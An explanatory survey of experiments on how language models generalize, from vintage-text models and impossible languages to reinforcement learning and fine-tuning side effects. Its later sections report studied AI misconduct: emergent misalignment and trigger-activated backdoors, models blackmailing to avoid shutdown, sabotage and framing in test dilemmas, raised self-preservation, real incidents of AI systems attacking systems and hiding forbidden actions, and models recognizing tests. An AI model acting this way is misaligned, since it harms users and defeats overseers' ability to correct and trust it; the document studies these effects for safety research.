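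Training a vintage model to be a chatbot can also leak modern influences into it. Talkie's developers used Claude to rate its answers in this training, and an earlier version ended up writing in listicles. TypewriterLM's developers accepted a training answer only if its words came from a historical passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the". This keeps out modern vocabulary, but a modern model still wrote or selected some of the training material.

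### Old models and modern questions

A vintage model can fail a test because of its wording. Luo and colleagues examined this with HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. They removed examples that required modern knowledge, then had Claude rewrite part of the remainder in the style of the 1800s, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

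| Model | Modern wording | Old wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |

On the rewritten questions, Qwen's lead over talkie shrank from 15 points to less than 2, so most of the apparent difference in common sense came from familiarity with the style. The result is also weak evidence against the idea that the modern models' skill was independent of wording, although the rewritten questions may be awkward in ways that lower modern models' scores more.

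### Attempts to rediscover modern physics

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a feature in *Nature*, describes the experiment. Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One answer included the suggestion that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but the model didn't develop it. Most of its answers failed, sounding like physics of the period but showing little grasp of how the phenomena were related.

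Hla also gave the model the thought experiment about a person in an elevator who can't tell acceleration from gravity. That hint contains the step that Zahavy considers impossible for a language model, so even a correct answer would have been little evidence that the model could take that step itself.

*GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the page for one version of the model, reports that some material from after 1900 also leaked into the standard version's training data. Hla built a stricter version and trained it further on filtered physics texts. *GPT-1905* describes a sibling trained on about 40 billion tokens, with a cutoff just before Einstein's papers on special relativity and the photon. Its training data covers Max Planck's early work on energy quanta, so it is better suited than a model with a 1900 cutoff for testing the step that followed Planck's work.

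These failures are very weak evidence about frontier models. GPT-1900 gets 37% on easy school science questions, only 12 points better than guessing, so neither side would expect it to derive quantum mechanics.

Suppose the optimists about generalization give a small vintage model a 1% chance of passing an Einstein test, while the sceptics give it 0.01%. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.99, so it should change almost nobody's mind. A pass has a ratio of 100. But if there is also a 2% chance that a leak in the training data reveals the theory, and the model then passes whichever side is right, the ratio for a pass drops to about 1.5. Keeping it above 10 would require a leak chance below about 0.1%, which can't be guaranteed with any current filter.

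With larger models, both a pass and a failure would be more informative. If the optimists gave a much stronger vintage model a 50% chance of passing and the sceptics gave it 1%, a failure would halve the odds that the optimists are right. A pass would multiply those odds by about 17, even with a 2% chance of a leak that would produce a pass by itself.

A clean pass would refute the claim that a language model can't found a new physical theory from text, at least for the cutoff and hints used. It wouldn't show that the model can choose its own problems, because the testers picked one they knew was important and solvable. One success out of many discoveries might also be luck. It would be better to test several targets of varying difficulty, and Levine and colleagues suggest three for talkie: the helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the xerography patent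 of 1942. Even if a model reached only the easier ones, the result would help show how far it generalizes.

Another approach avoids retraining. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without the field's usual terminology and asks existing models to solve them. This is much cheaper and works with the strongest models. However, the discoveries are still in the training data, so a model may recognize one despite the changed wording.

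### Backtesting research questions

Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, tries to build a benchmark for asking questions, perhaps in response to Ord's complaint that nobody has a good one. The paper adapts the method investors use to test trading strategies on old prices. A system reads scientific papers from before a cutoff date and proposes research questions, which nobody may edit afterwards. A judge then looks at later papers to see whether scientists answered each question, made progress on it, asked it themselves or ignored it. The judge separately records whether later evidence supported or refuted the assumption behind the question.

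The pilot used astronomy papers up to the end of 2020. A system that maps how pieces of evidence relate to one another proposed ten questions. Later papers answered two and partly addressed seven, and scientists independently posed the tenth. One of the answered questions challenged a published claim that the planet HD 209458b has very little water in its atmosphere. Three later analyses refuted the claim.

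Mao's larger follow-up shows that ten out of ten is not an impressive score. Scientists engaged with 73% of questions produced by filling in random templates, and with 96% of questions from a language model prompted directly. At the 96% rate, an ordinary model would get ten out of ten about two times in three. The share of questions that scientists later answered was more informative. It was 39% for methods that start with the structure of the evidence and 15% for direct prompting.

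The language models in this study had been trained on much of the later literature, which would invalidate an Einstein test. Mao tested whether this affected the results by using four cutoffs between 2010 and 2024. For the last cutoff, the later papers were published after the model was trained. If the model had been recalling answers, scientists should have answered a smaller share of its questions at that cutoff. The share stayed about the same and was no higher than for random templates. Memory seems to have helped the model choose popular topics and familiar wording, but not predict specific results.

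The grading is the weak point, because two people who labelled the same 90 items agreed with a kappa of only 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Leading AI models agreed with one another much more, at 0.60, so relying on their agreement alone would have made the labels look far more reliable than they are. The comparisons between methods held when Mao tried three different judges, so they are more trustworthy than the percentages. Mao has also frozen 200 new questions to be scored against papers from 2027 to 2030, which no current model can have read.

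### Deleting a construction

Excluding all training data from after a certain date removes many ideas at once. Researchers can test a more specific question by removing only one pattern and keeping the rest of the data.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days". The construction is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. It is also rare, so a model that accepts it might have memorized some examples. Misra and Mahowald trained small language models on about 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear while growing up, and others on the same text with the construction removed.

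The experiment compared the probability each model gave to correct phrases, such as "a beautiful five days", with the probability it gave to faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a beautiful days". Models that had never seen the construction still preferred the correct form more often than chance, though less often than models that had seen it.

To find out why, the researchers also deleted related patterns. Phrases like "a few days" also combine "a" with a plural noun, and removing them made the models worse at the missing construction. In another experiment, models generalized better when their training examples were more varied. Seeing a construction with many different adjectives and nouns gives a model stronger evidence that it is a pattern instead of a fixed expression.

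This is unusually direct evidence about how a model generalizes, because the experimenters changed the training data and observed the effect. It refutes the view that a model can handle a rare construction only by remembering instances of it. But sceptics who say that models blend similar cases could also have predicted the result, and the finding that "a few days" was important supports them. The design is best at identifying which similar cases matter. Two camps that disagree about how far models can generalize from similar cases could use it by deleting closer and closer relatives of a pattern and predicting when the model will start to fail.

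The method assumes that the search finds every instance of the construction, including misspelled ones. Deleting sentences also reduces the amount of training data, so a fair control requires deleting the same number of unrelated sentences.

### Impossible languages

Linguists have used altered training data to address a different claim. Noam Chomsky has long argued that children are born with strong expectations about what a language can be like. In a 2023 essay in the *New York Times*, he and two co-authors argued that systems like ChatGPT can learn languages with equal ease whether or not humans could acquire them. If so, we can learn little about human language from the success of language models.

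Kallini and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested Chomsky's claim by altering English text and training small GPT-2 models on the results. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, and others reversed them. In another version, a marker showing whether a verb was singular or plural appeared four words after the verb. No known human language has a grammatical rule that depends on counting words in this way. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions, which counts against the claim as stated.

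How strongly the result counts as evidence depends on how the text was altered. Random shuffling destroys information, so any system that predicts the next word will do worse, whether or not its expectations resemble a child's. The counting rule is a better test because it is perfectly regular.

The linguist Tim Hunter also objected to that comparison. The control version put the marker immediately after the verb, so the two versions differed in how far the marker was from the verb. Neither used the kind of rule that linguists consider natural, which depends on how words group into phrases. A fair rival to "four words later" would be a rule such as "at the end of the next phrase", with a similar average distance. The scrambled alphabet had the same problem.

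Later studies that went beyond English produced mixed results. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, used 12 languages and found that GPT-2 could largely distinguish real languages from impossible versions of them. Ziv and colleagues (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, tried a wider range of languages and alterations and found that the model usually learned the impossible versions about as easily as the real ones.

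The original claim that models learn every language equally easily looks too strong, since some alterations clearly make a language harder for them to learn. The claim that models share human expectations about language has also lost support. Both sides could agree in advance on a set of impossible languages that are as predictable as English and differ from it only in the type of rule. Testing models on these languages would distinguish between the two claims much better than another shuffling experiment.

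These experiments matter to the wider dispute because they measure inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. The training data never fully determine what a model should do on a new case, so what it does also depends on its inductive bias.

### A world of orbiting planets

Experimenters who simulate a world know both the training data and the rule that generated it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model predicted where a planet would go next very well, even in new solar systems.

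The researchers then tested whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravity. They trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, then used a program that searches for a short formula to describe its answers, but the resulting formula wasn't Newton's. 张 reports that the model produced different laws of gravity for different solar systems, each with its own mistakes.

The high score on orbits, like the protein-folding score, has two possible explanations. A model could predict paths by applying a law of gravity, or by continuing each curve the way orbits usually go. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits from their usual shape decades before Newton published his law of gravity. The test on forces distinguishes between the two explanations, and the result favours curve-fitting.

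The model could do well in training without representing forces, so it would be surprising if it had learned Newton's law when something simpler was enough. The result shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a correct theory, but a model might still find the theory if the task required it. A frontier language model can also write down a candidate formula and test it against data, which this model could not do.

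Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, seems to make a similar distinction. According to 张, Mullainathan still doubts that AI models can infer universal laws from sparse data, but regards the AI disproof of Erdős's conjecture as a real conceptual advance. He thinks the AI introduced some small new abstractions, though it also combined ideas already in the literature.

### A language with five kinds of word

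*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) used an even simpler world to study when generalization appears. One theory, which the paper attributes to Morris and colleagues, is that language models first memorize specific examples and begin to generalize only when they have no capacity left to memorize more.

Their first invented language has 250 words in five categories of 50, called M, N, P, Q and U. An M word is always followed by an N word, and a P word by a Q word. The U words are filler. This allows 5,000 pairs, and each pair occurs once in the full set of sentences. The researchers trained models on 80% of the sentences and held back the rest. A certain M word and a certain N word could therefore each appear many times in training but never together. A model can get the held-back pairs right only by learning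 that any N word may follow any M word.

The models learned this early in training. A middle-sized one had essentially mastered it after about 1,000 steps. The researchers also gave the models artificial words, made by mixing the numerical representations of M and P words. The models predicted an N word after mixtures closer to M and a Q word after mixtures closer to P, and their predictions changed smoothly in between. They had apparently learned something about the space between real words, where there was no training data.

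Training then continued for 500,000 steps, and the largest model gradually lost this structure. By the end, even an artificial word at the exact centre of the M words no longer led it to predict an N word, though it still did fairly well with real words.

A second language made it possible to put a number on memorization. It has 60 words in six categories of ten. Each sentence has one word from each category, in one of two allowed orders, which gives 2 million grammatical sentences. A model that knew the grammar perfectly but remembered no particular sentence would spread its probability evenly over all of them:

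information per sentence = log₂(2 × 10⁶) ≈ 20.9 bits

A model that guessed uniformly at random would need 6 × log₂ 60, or about 35.4 bits, per sentence. If a model needs fewer than 20.9 bits for a sentence from its training data, it must have memorized specific examples. At first, the bits needed for training sentences and new sentences fell together towards 20.9. Later, the larger models needed fewer than 20.9 bits for training sentences and became worse at new ones.

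This is good evidence against the theory that memorization must come first, at least for these models. It also complicates the suggestion that memorization is a foundation for generalization. But the late decline may have little relevance to frontier systems. The first language had only 8,000 training sentences, so over 500,000 steps the model saw each one at least 60 times on average. TypewriterLM went through its historical texts fewer than three times. A popular benchmark question that appears on hundreds of websites may be a closer match to those repeated sentences.

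The result also does little to settle the main dispute between sceptics and optimists, because learning that words in a category are interchangeable is one of the easiest kinds of generalization. A model that blends similar cases would learn this.

### Which kind of control is worth having

The three designs give up different things to gain control over the data:

| Design | What experimenters know about the training data | Typical scale | Relevance to frontier systems |
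|---|---|---|---|
| Vintage models | Roughly what is missing, with some leaks | Up to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens | Moderate, and growing with size |
| Removed evidence | Almost exactly which pattern is missing | About 100 million words | Good for mechanisms, weak for limits |
| Invented worlds | Everything, including the true rule | Often only thousands of short sequences | Weak unless larger models show the same effect |

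An invented world is best for disagreements about a mechanism, such as whether accurate prediction requires the correct law. A small model can refute a claim that something must always happen, but it can't show what a model thousands of times larger is unable to do. Vintage models are better for disputes about how far ability extends, provided the experimenters train several sizes and look at the trend. The supply of historical text limits how far they can extend that trend, since even a trillion tokens is far less than the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3.

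AI companies could run a stronger version of the deletion experiment. When a company is about to train a frontier model anyway, it could leave out one small subject, such as a minor branch of mathematics or a little-used programming language. Most of the extra cost would come from the filtering. Outside experts would record how well they expected the model to learn the subject from a short textbook, and the company would then test it. Afterwards the company could train a copy on the missing material, as a control for difficulty. The filter would probably miss some passages, but the experiment would involve the models that people disagree about.

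## Fine-tuning experiments on what carries over

Fine-tuning means training a trained model a little further, usually on a narrow set of examples. Researchers test a model, fine-tune a copy on something like algebra or insecure code, and then test the copy on other things. They don't need to know what the original model learned from, because the copy started with the same knowledge. Any difference between the two too large to be chance comes from the extra training. The method also works on large models that few researchers could afford to train from scratch.

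If the fine-tuned copy improves, the fine-tuning may have taught it something new, or it may have been a form of elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, repeated sampling or training to bring out what a model can already do.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers make reasoning models through reinforcement learning. They have a language model attempt problems with checkable answers, then adjust it to make the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. Many researchers think this training teaches models new ways of reasoning, much as Go programs discovered strategies that nobody had taught them. Sceptics think it only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally. If they are right, the base model (the model before this training) limits what the training can achieve.

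A rise in accuracy from 30% to 60% fits both views. To separate them, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each try, then for that problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A 1% chance per try becomes a 92% chance over 256 tries. Here is an invented test with two problems:

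| Model | Chance per try, problem 1 | Chance per try, problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better on a single try, but it can no longer solve problem 2. If reinforcement learning adds abilities, the trained model should stay ahead however many tries (k) each model gets, but the base model should catch up as k grows if training only makes known solutions more likely.

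Yue and colleagues compared base models with their trained versions, using Qwen and Llama models for mathematics and Qwen-based models for programming and problems with pictures. The trained versions solved more problems on the first try, but the base models usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version did. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on a single try, while pass@256 fell.

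The base model could have reached some correct answers by lucky guessing. Answers in AIME, a US school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so pure guessing would find the right one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the base model got right. It had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school arithmetic problems and five of six AIME problems. The pattern was the same for programming problems, where guessing is much harder because a program must pass a set of tests.

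The study also had a positive control, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's written solutions (distillation). This model scored well above its base model at every k, so pass@k can detect an expanded range of abilities when there is one.

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. Researchers at NVIDIA soon replied with *ProRL* (2025), training a small model for over 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model was weak, and on some mathematics tests the trained model could still solve a narrower range of problems than its base. The two results are compatible, because Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics, which their base models were already fairly good at. *Curriculum Reinforcement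 Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond its base.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million tries, so even pass@256 will be close to zero. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model will solve the problem 36% of the time. A sceptic can say that the base model could already do every step, while an optimist can say that it could not do the problem. Before running the experiment, the two sides need to agree on the number of attempts (k), the length of the problems and how large an improvement would count as new. The proofs of 2026 don't settle this, because they don't show what the models that produced them could do before reinforcement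 learning.

### When random rewards raise scores

Gains from this kind of training became harder to interpret after researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, so that a wrong answer was as likely to earn one as a right answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the research, reports that the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. About three quarters of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning therefore didn't depend on the rewards being right.

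The review describes three competing explanations. One is a side effect of the training method, which limits how much a token's probability can rise in a single update. If the limit is 20%, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%, but a token at 90% is not held back because its limit would be above 100%. The limit therefore restrains rare choices and strengthens the model's existing habits. Qwen's habits include reasoning in the style of computer code, which may help it with mathematics.

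Another explanation is contamination. The Qwen model could complete over half of the MATH-500 problems from memory, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with random or even wrong rewards causes the Qwen model to retrieve memorized answers. That would explain why Llama models gained little or got worse, and why the Qwen gains largely vanished on AIME problems from 2025, which were written after the model's release. Those gains might also have vanished because the AIME problems are harder, but in the contamination study, only correct rewards produced stable gains on a newly created, uncontaminated benchmark.

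The third explanation is that random rewards can help any sufficiently strong model. Its supporters calculate that the side effect of the limit is too small to matter, and report gains in some models outside the Qwen family. Prompts complicate the comparison further, because their format can substantially change the scores of Qwen's mathematics models before training (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025). Some of the gain in a given study may therefore only make up for a bad prompt.

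Contamination probably explains much of the famous Qwen result, but the studies used different models, prompts and training settings, so nobody can yet say how much. It also weakens part of the evidence from Yue and colleagues. A base model that had memorized a solution would probably produce it at least once in 256 tries, which would look like a hidden ability to reason. But contamination can't easily explain their whole result, because they found the same pattern with Llama and on recent programming problems.

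Random rewards have since become a research tool. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied correct and random rewards to versions of a model saved at different points in its original training. Early versions barely improved with either. Later ones improved with correct rewards, and in the middle of training some also reached high accuracy with random ones. Since random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, any gain from them must come from what the model already has. Experiments that test whether reinforcement learning adds a new ability should therefore also train a copy on random rewards, and count only the difference between the two gains. For Qwen on MATH-500, that difference was 7.7 points.

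### From mathematics to other subjects

Sceptics and optimists also disagree about whether practice on checkable problems helps with other work. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields. Because those models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model only on mathematics, some by reinforcement learning and some by imitating written solutions. The copies trained by reinforcement learning did well in other fields, while those trained by imitation often lost general abilities.

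This is better evidence for transfer of skill than the success of commercial reasoning models is. It is still weak evidence about transfer to business plans or novels, because most of the other tasks, such as science questions and coding, also had checkable answers. Comparing a model's project plans before and after mathematical training, as suggested earlier, would provide better evidence. The test should include a copy of the model given the same amount of training with random rewards, and judges who don't know which copy wrote which plan.

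### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior as well as its abilities, sometimes unexpectedly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with security holes it didn't mention. The examples contained nothing else objectionable. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including praise for Nazis and claims that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave almost no such answers.

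The control conditions make the experiment persuasive. A copy trained on secure code behaved normally, so training on code was not the cause. Another copy was trained on the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for the code for a computer security class. It also behaved normally, so the implied intention to harm the user apparently mattered, rather than the code itself. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this model was misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

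Before publishing, Betley and colleagues checked whether other researchers would have expected their results. They gave these researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Mixing them in was a good precaution, because people who already know a result tend to think they would have predicted it. The survey shows that the results were unexpected, but because it collected ratings of surprise rather than probabilities, it doesn't show which theory of generalization they favour, or by how much.

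One popular explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning selects among them. An assistant that secretly sabotages its users' code is probably a malicious character, so a model fine-tuned to do this behaves maliciously elsewhere too. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misbehaviour is broad but uneven across questions, and that the model's internal activity before the harmful fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would go wrong. That supports the idea that the outcome depends on tendencies already in the model, and it gives researchers something to measure in advance.

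### Predicting side effects on 24 traits

Hunter and colleagues turned the question into a forecasting problem. They chose 24 traits, such as sycophancy, power-seeking, cooperation and concern for animals. They fine-tuned three models towards one trait at a time, using 50 example answers, and measured how much the other traits changed, an effect they call spillover. They also tried to produce each trait by other methods, including reinforcement learning and system prompts (standing instructions a model receives before a conversation).

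The table shows how well different methods predicted the side effects of fine-tuning on example answers, measured by rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means the method ranked the side effects in exactly the right order, and 0 means its ranking was no help.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
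| The model's average change when trained on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on nothing in particular | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecasts about itself | 0.24 |

Trying the training on another model predicted the results about twice as well as asking Claude, a leading AI, to reason about it. Claude could read the test questions and scoring rules. Hunter and colleagues also gave it several theories of generalization to work from, but none clearly beat its own judgement. Claude made one forecast for all three models, so it couldn't predict differences between them. The study didn't test human experts, though the emergent misalignment survey suggests that they would struggle too.

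The system prompt predicts the side effects no better than the assumption that a model changes in the same way whatever trait it is trained on, since both score 0.58. Hunter and colleagues call this common change drift. In Qwen3.5-9B it mostly moved the model back towards its base version, as if almost any fine-tuning removed some of the assistant's trained character. Some of the 0.71 may also come from drift that the models share. A fairer test would subtract the drift and score forecasters on the remaining change, which depends on the trait.

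Some side effects are worrying. Training a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.1 standard deviations. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, although human psychology would suggest the reverse. However, the researchers trained each combination only once and used an AI judge to score the results. The training examples also never isolated a single trait, so an answer written to show cooperation may have included hints of compliance.

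Which model writes the examples can matter as well as what they contain. In a related experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on ordinary answers written by other models, and its traits generally moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports a similar result. For some sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed an unwanted behaviour, such as blackmail in a contrived scenario, but deleting the prompts and answers did not. Experimenters who want to attribute a side effect to what the examples teach should therefore have at least two models write the examples.

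What carries over also depends on the training method. For the same traits, spillover from reinforcement learning had a correlation of only 0.42 with spillover from training on example answers. This counts against a strong version of the character theory, in which training towards a given trait should select much the same character whatever the method. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to investigate the difference by measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common.

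### Can good conduct carry over?

If narrow training on bad behaviour changes how a model behaves in other situations, narrow training on good behaviour might too. Anthropic tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) by fine-tuning copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different examples and measuring how often they misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Others involve sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

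| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind, with the model explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

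Training on examples of the right action had little effect, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for the action worked much better. The advice examples are the most interesting for generalization because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on these examples matched the best result with less than a twenty-eighth of the text.

The large set of dilemmas and the small set of advice worked equally well on the dilemma test. A low score on that test could still reflect a narrow habit, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit of the models' conduct. The copies trained on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve on the audit, while the copy trained on giving advice had the lowest overall rate of misbehaviour.

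Another experiment fine-tuned a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and stories about admirable AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In separate runs, improvements from such documents survived later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they mostly used small and medium-sized models, and that good scores on their tests can't rule out harmful behavior in other situations.

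Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the same company, was more pessimistic. It says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

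Both accounts could be true. Kutasov and colleagues reported the best of the many methods they tried, and their first attempt generalized poorly. They also tested older models on fictional dilemmas, whereas the recent incidents involved newer models and real systems. Other research suggests that the result depends on earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different values, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning, and the models generalized in different directions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents devised fixes for ten known faults, such as deception, and the best fixes also worked on a held-out benchmark, in long simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But these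 faults were well understood and already had public tests.

### An experiment to reconcile the two accounts

An experiment to reconcile the optimistic and pessimistic accounts should vary both the kind of training and how much the test differs from it. Anthropic could make four copies of a recent model and train one on good behaviour in dilemmas, one on the same behaviour with reasons, one on giving advice, and one on neutral text of the same length to measure drift. It could repeat this with a smaller model to see whether size matters.

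Each copy would then take three sets of tests: dilemmas like those in training, short simulated tasks that allow different kinds of misconduct, and long unsupervised jobs with working tools on an isolated network. People who hadn't seen the training examples should write the last two sets, because those who wrote the examples might unconsciously choose situations the examples cover.

The main measure would be how much of the improvement remains as the tests become less like the training. Suppose the copy trained on neutral text misbehaves in 10% of the long jobs. The two sides could agree to say good conduct has carried over if the advice copy misbehaves in 5% or fewer. If the optimists give this a 75% chance and the pessimists give it 25%, that result would favour the optimists by a likelihood ratio of 3. Telling 10% from 5% reliably would take roughly 430 jobs for each copy, which is expensive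 but possible for a company that already runs automated audits.

The testers should also control for the possibility that a model behaves well in the long jobs only because it recognizes them as tests, which its written reasoning may not reveal. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. They should therefore also look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity, and compare its conduct in jobs with and without such signs.

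## Predictions recorded before the result

The proposed experiment on good conduct could favour one camp by 3 to 1, but only if both camps record their predictions of 75% and 25% before anyone sees the results. Otherwise each can say afterwards that it expected what happened. If the model passes, someone might claim to have given a pass an 80% chance, and if it fails, the same person might claim to have given a failure an 80% chance. Those probabilities add up to 160%, when they should total 100%. People make this mistake without noticing, which is why Betley's team surveyed other researchers before publishing the results on emergent misalignment.

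Experts can commit to predictions in several ways. In a pre-registered study, the experimenter commits in advance to hypotheses, measures and an analysis. In a bet, two people agree on an event, a deadline and a way of judging it. In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities on many questions, and the organizers score them. Pre-registration also sets how the evidence will be gathered, which bettors and forecasters usually can't control.

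### Pre-registration in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers rarely preregister their experiments. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 that tried a strict version of the practice. Researchers submitted an idea and an experimental plan without results, and reviewers judged the plan. Those whose plans were accepted then ran the experiments and could publish the results even if the idea had failed, whereas a new method in this field usually has to beat the previous best score to get attention.

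Two studies from 2026 applied pre-registration to questions about generalization. In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, JP Cacioli (2026), an independent researcher, trained small language models to see whether they would develop mutual exclusivity, a habit that helps children learn words. A child who sees a dog and an unfamiliar object and hears "look at the dax!" will usually assume that "dax" means the unfamiliar object, because the dog already has a name.

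Cacioli trained 45 models on about four million words of speech to children. There were three sizes of model and three lengths of training, which made nine groups of five. The models completed texts such as "there is a ball and a cup. that is a ball. this is a ...". A model with the children's habit should think "ball" less likely after the middle sentence, because the ball is already accounted for. A model that has learned that parents repeat themselves should think it more likely. Cacioli registered four hypotheses before training the models:

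| Hypothesis | Registered criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object makes the model expect that name again | Over half of cases in all nine groups | 85% to 100% of cases |
| Models favour made-up words at least as often when the text has no familiar object to rule out | All nine groups | All nine |
| The effect grows with every repetition | Over half of cases in all nine groups | Eight groups, with 12 of 25 cases in the ninth |
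| No group shows the children's habit | All nine groups | All nine |

The hypothesis about repetition had to hold in all nine groups and held in eight. Cacioli calls it partially confirmed, but strictly speaking it failed. The last hypothesis follows from the first one in the table, so there are three separate predictions rather than four.

A registered prediction can also be safe because earlier results already support it. Cacioli had already run a pilot in which a single model showed the repetition effect on all six pairs of objects. One of the nine groups had the same design as that model and predicted text about equally well, so it nearly repeated the pilot. The pilot hadn't shown whether the effect would hold for other sizes and lengths of training. Cacioli disclosed the pilot, so readers can take it into account.

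The effect did shrink as the models improved. Naming an object typically made its name three to four times as likely in the smallest models, but only 1.8 times as likely in the largest ones after the longest training. Anyone who wants to apply the study to large models would care most about whether the effect would disappear in a better model. A straight line through the results never reaches zero, but a logarithmic curve, which fits somewhat better, reaches it at a level of accuracy well beyond any of the 45 models. Cacioli concludes that the effect would level off before disappearing, but hadn't registered either curve in advance.

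### A registered failure

In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) tested a more abstract kind of generalization. Children learn that balls are round, and also that things with the same name tend to have the same shape, which helps them learn new words. Cacioli trained models on invented sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". Every blicket is "mundi", a shape word, while the words for colour and texture vary. The models then had to choose between two shape words for a noun that was not in their training data.

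The main hypothesis required a score of at least 65%, where guessing gives 50%, and at least 10 points more than models trained on scrambled text. The models scored 51% to 52%, about the same as the scrambled versions. They scored 100% on choosing the right shape for nouns they had trained on.

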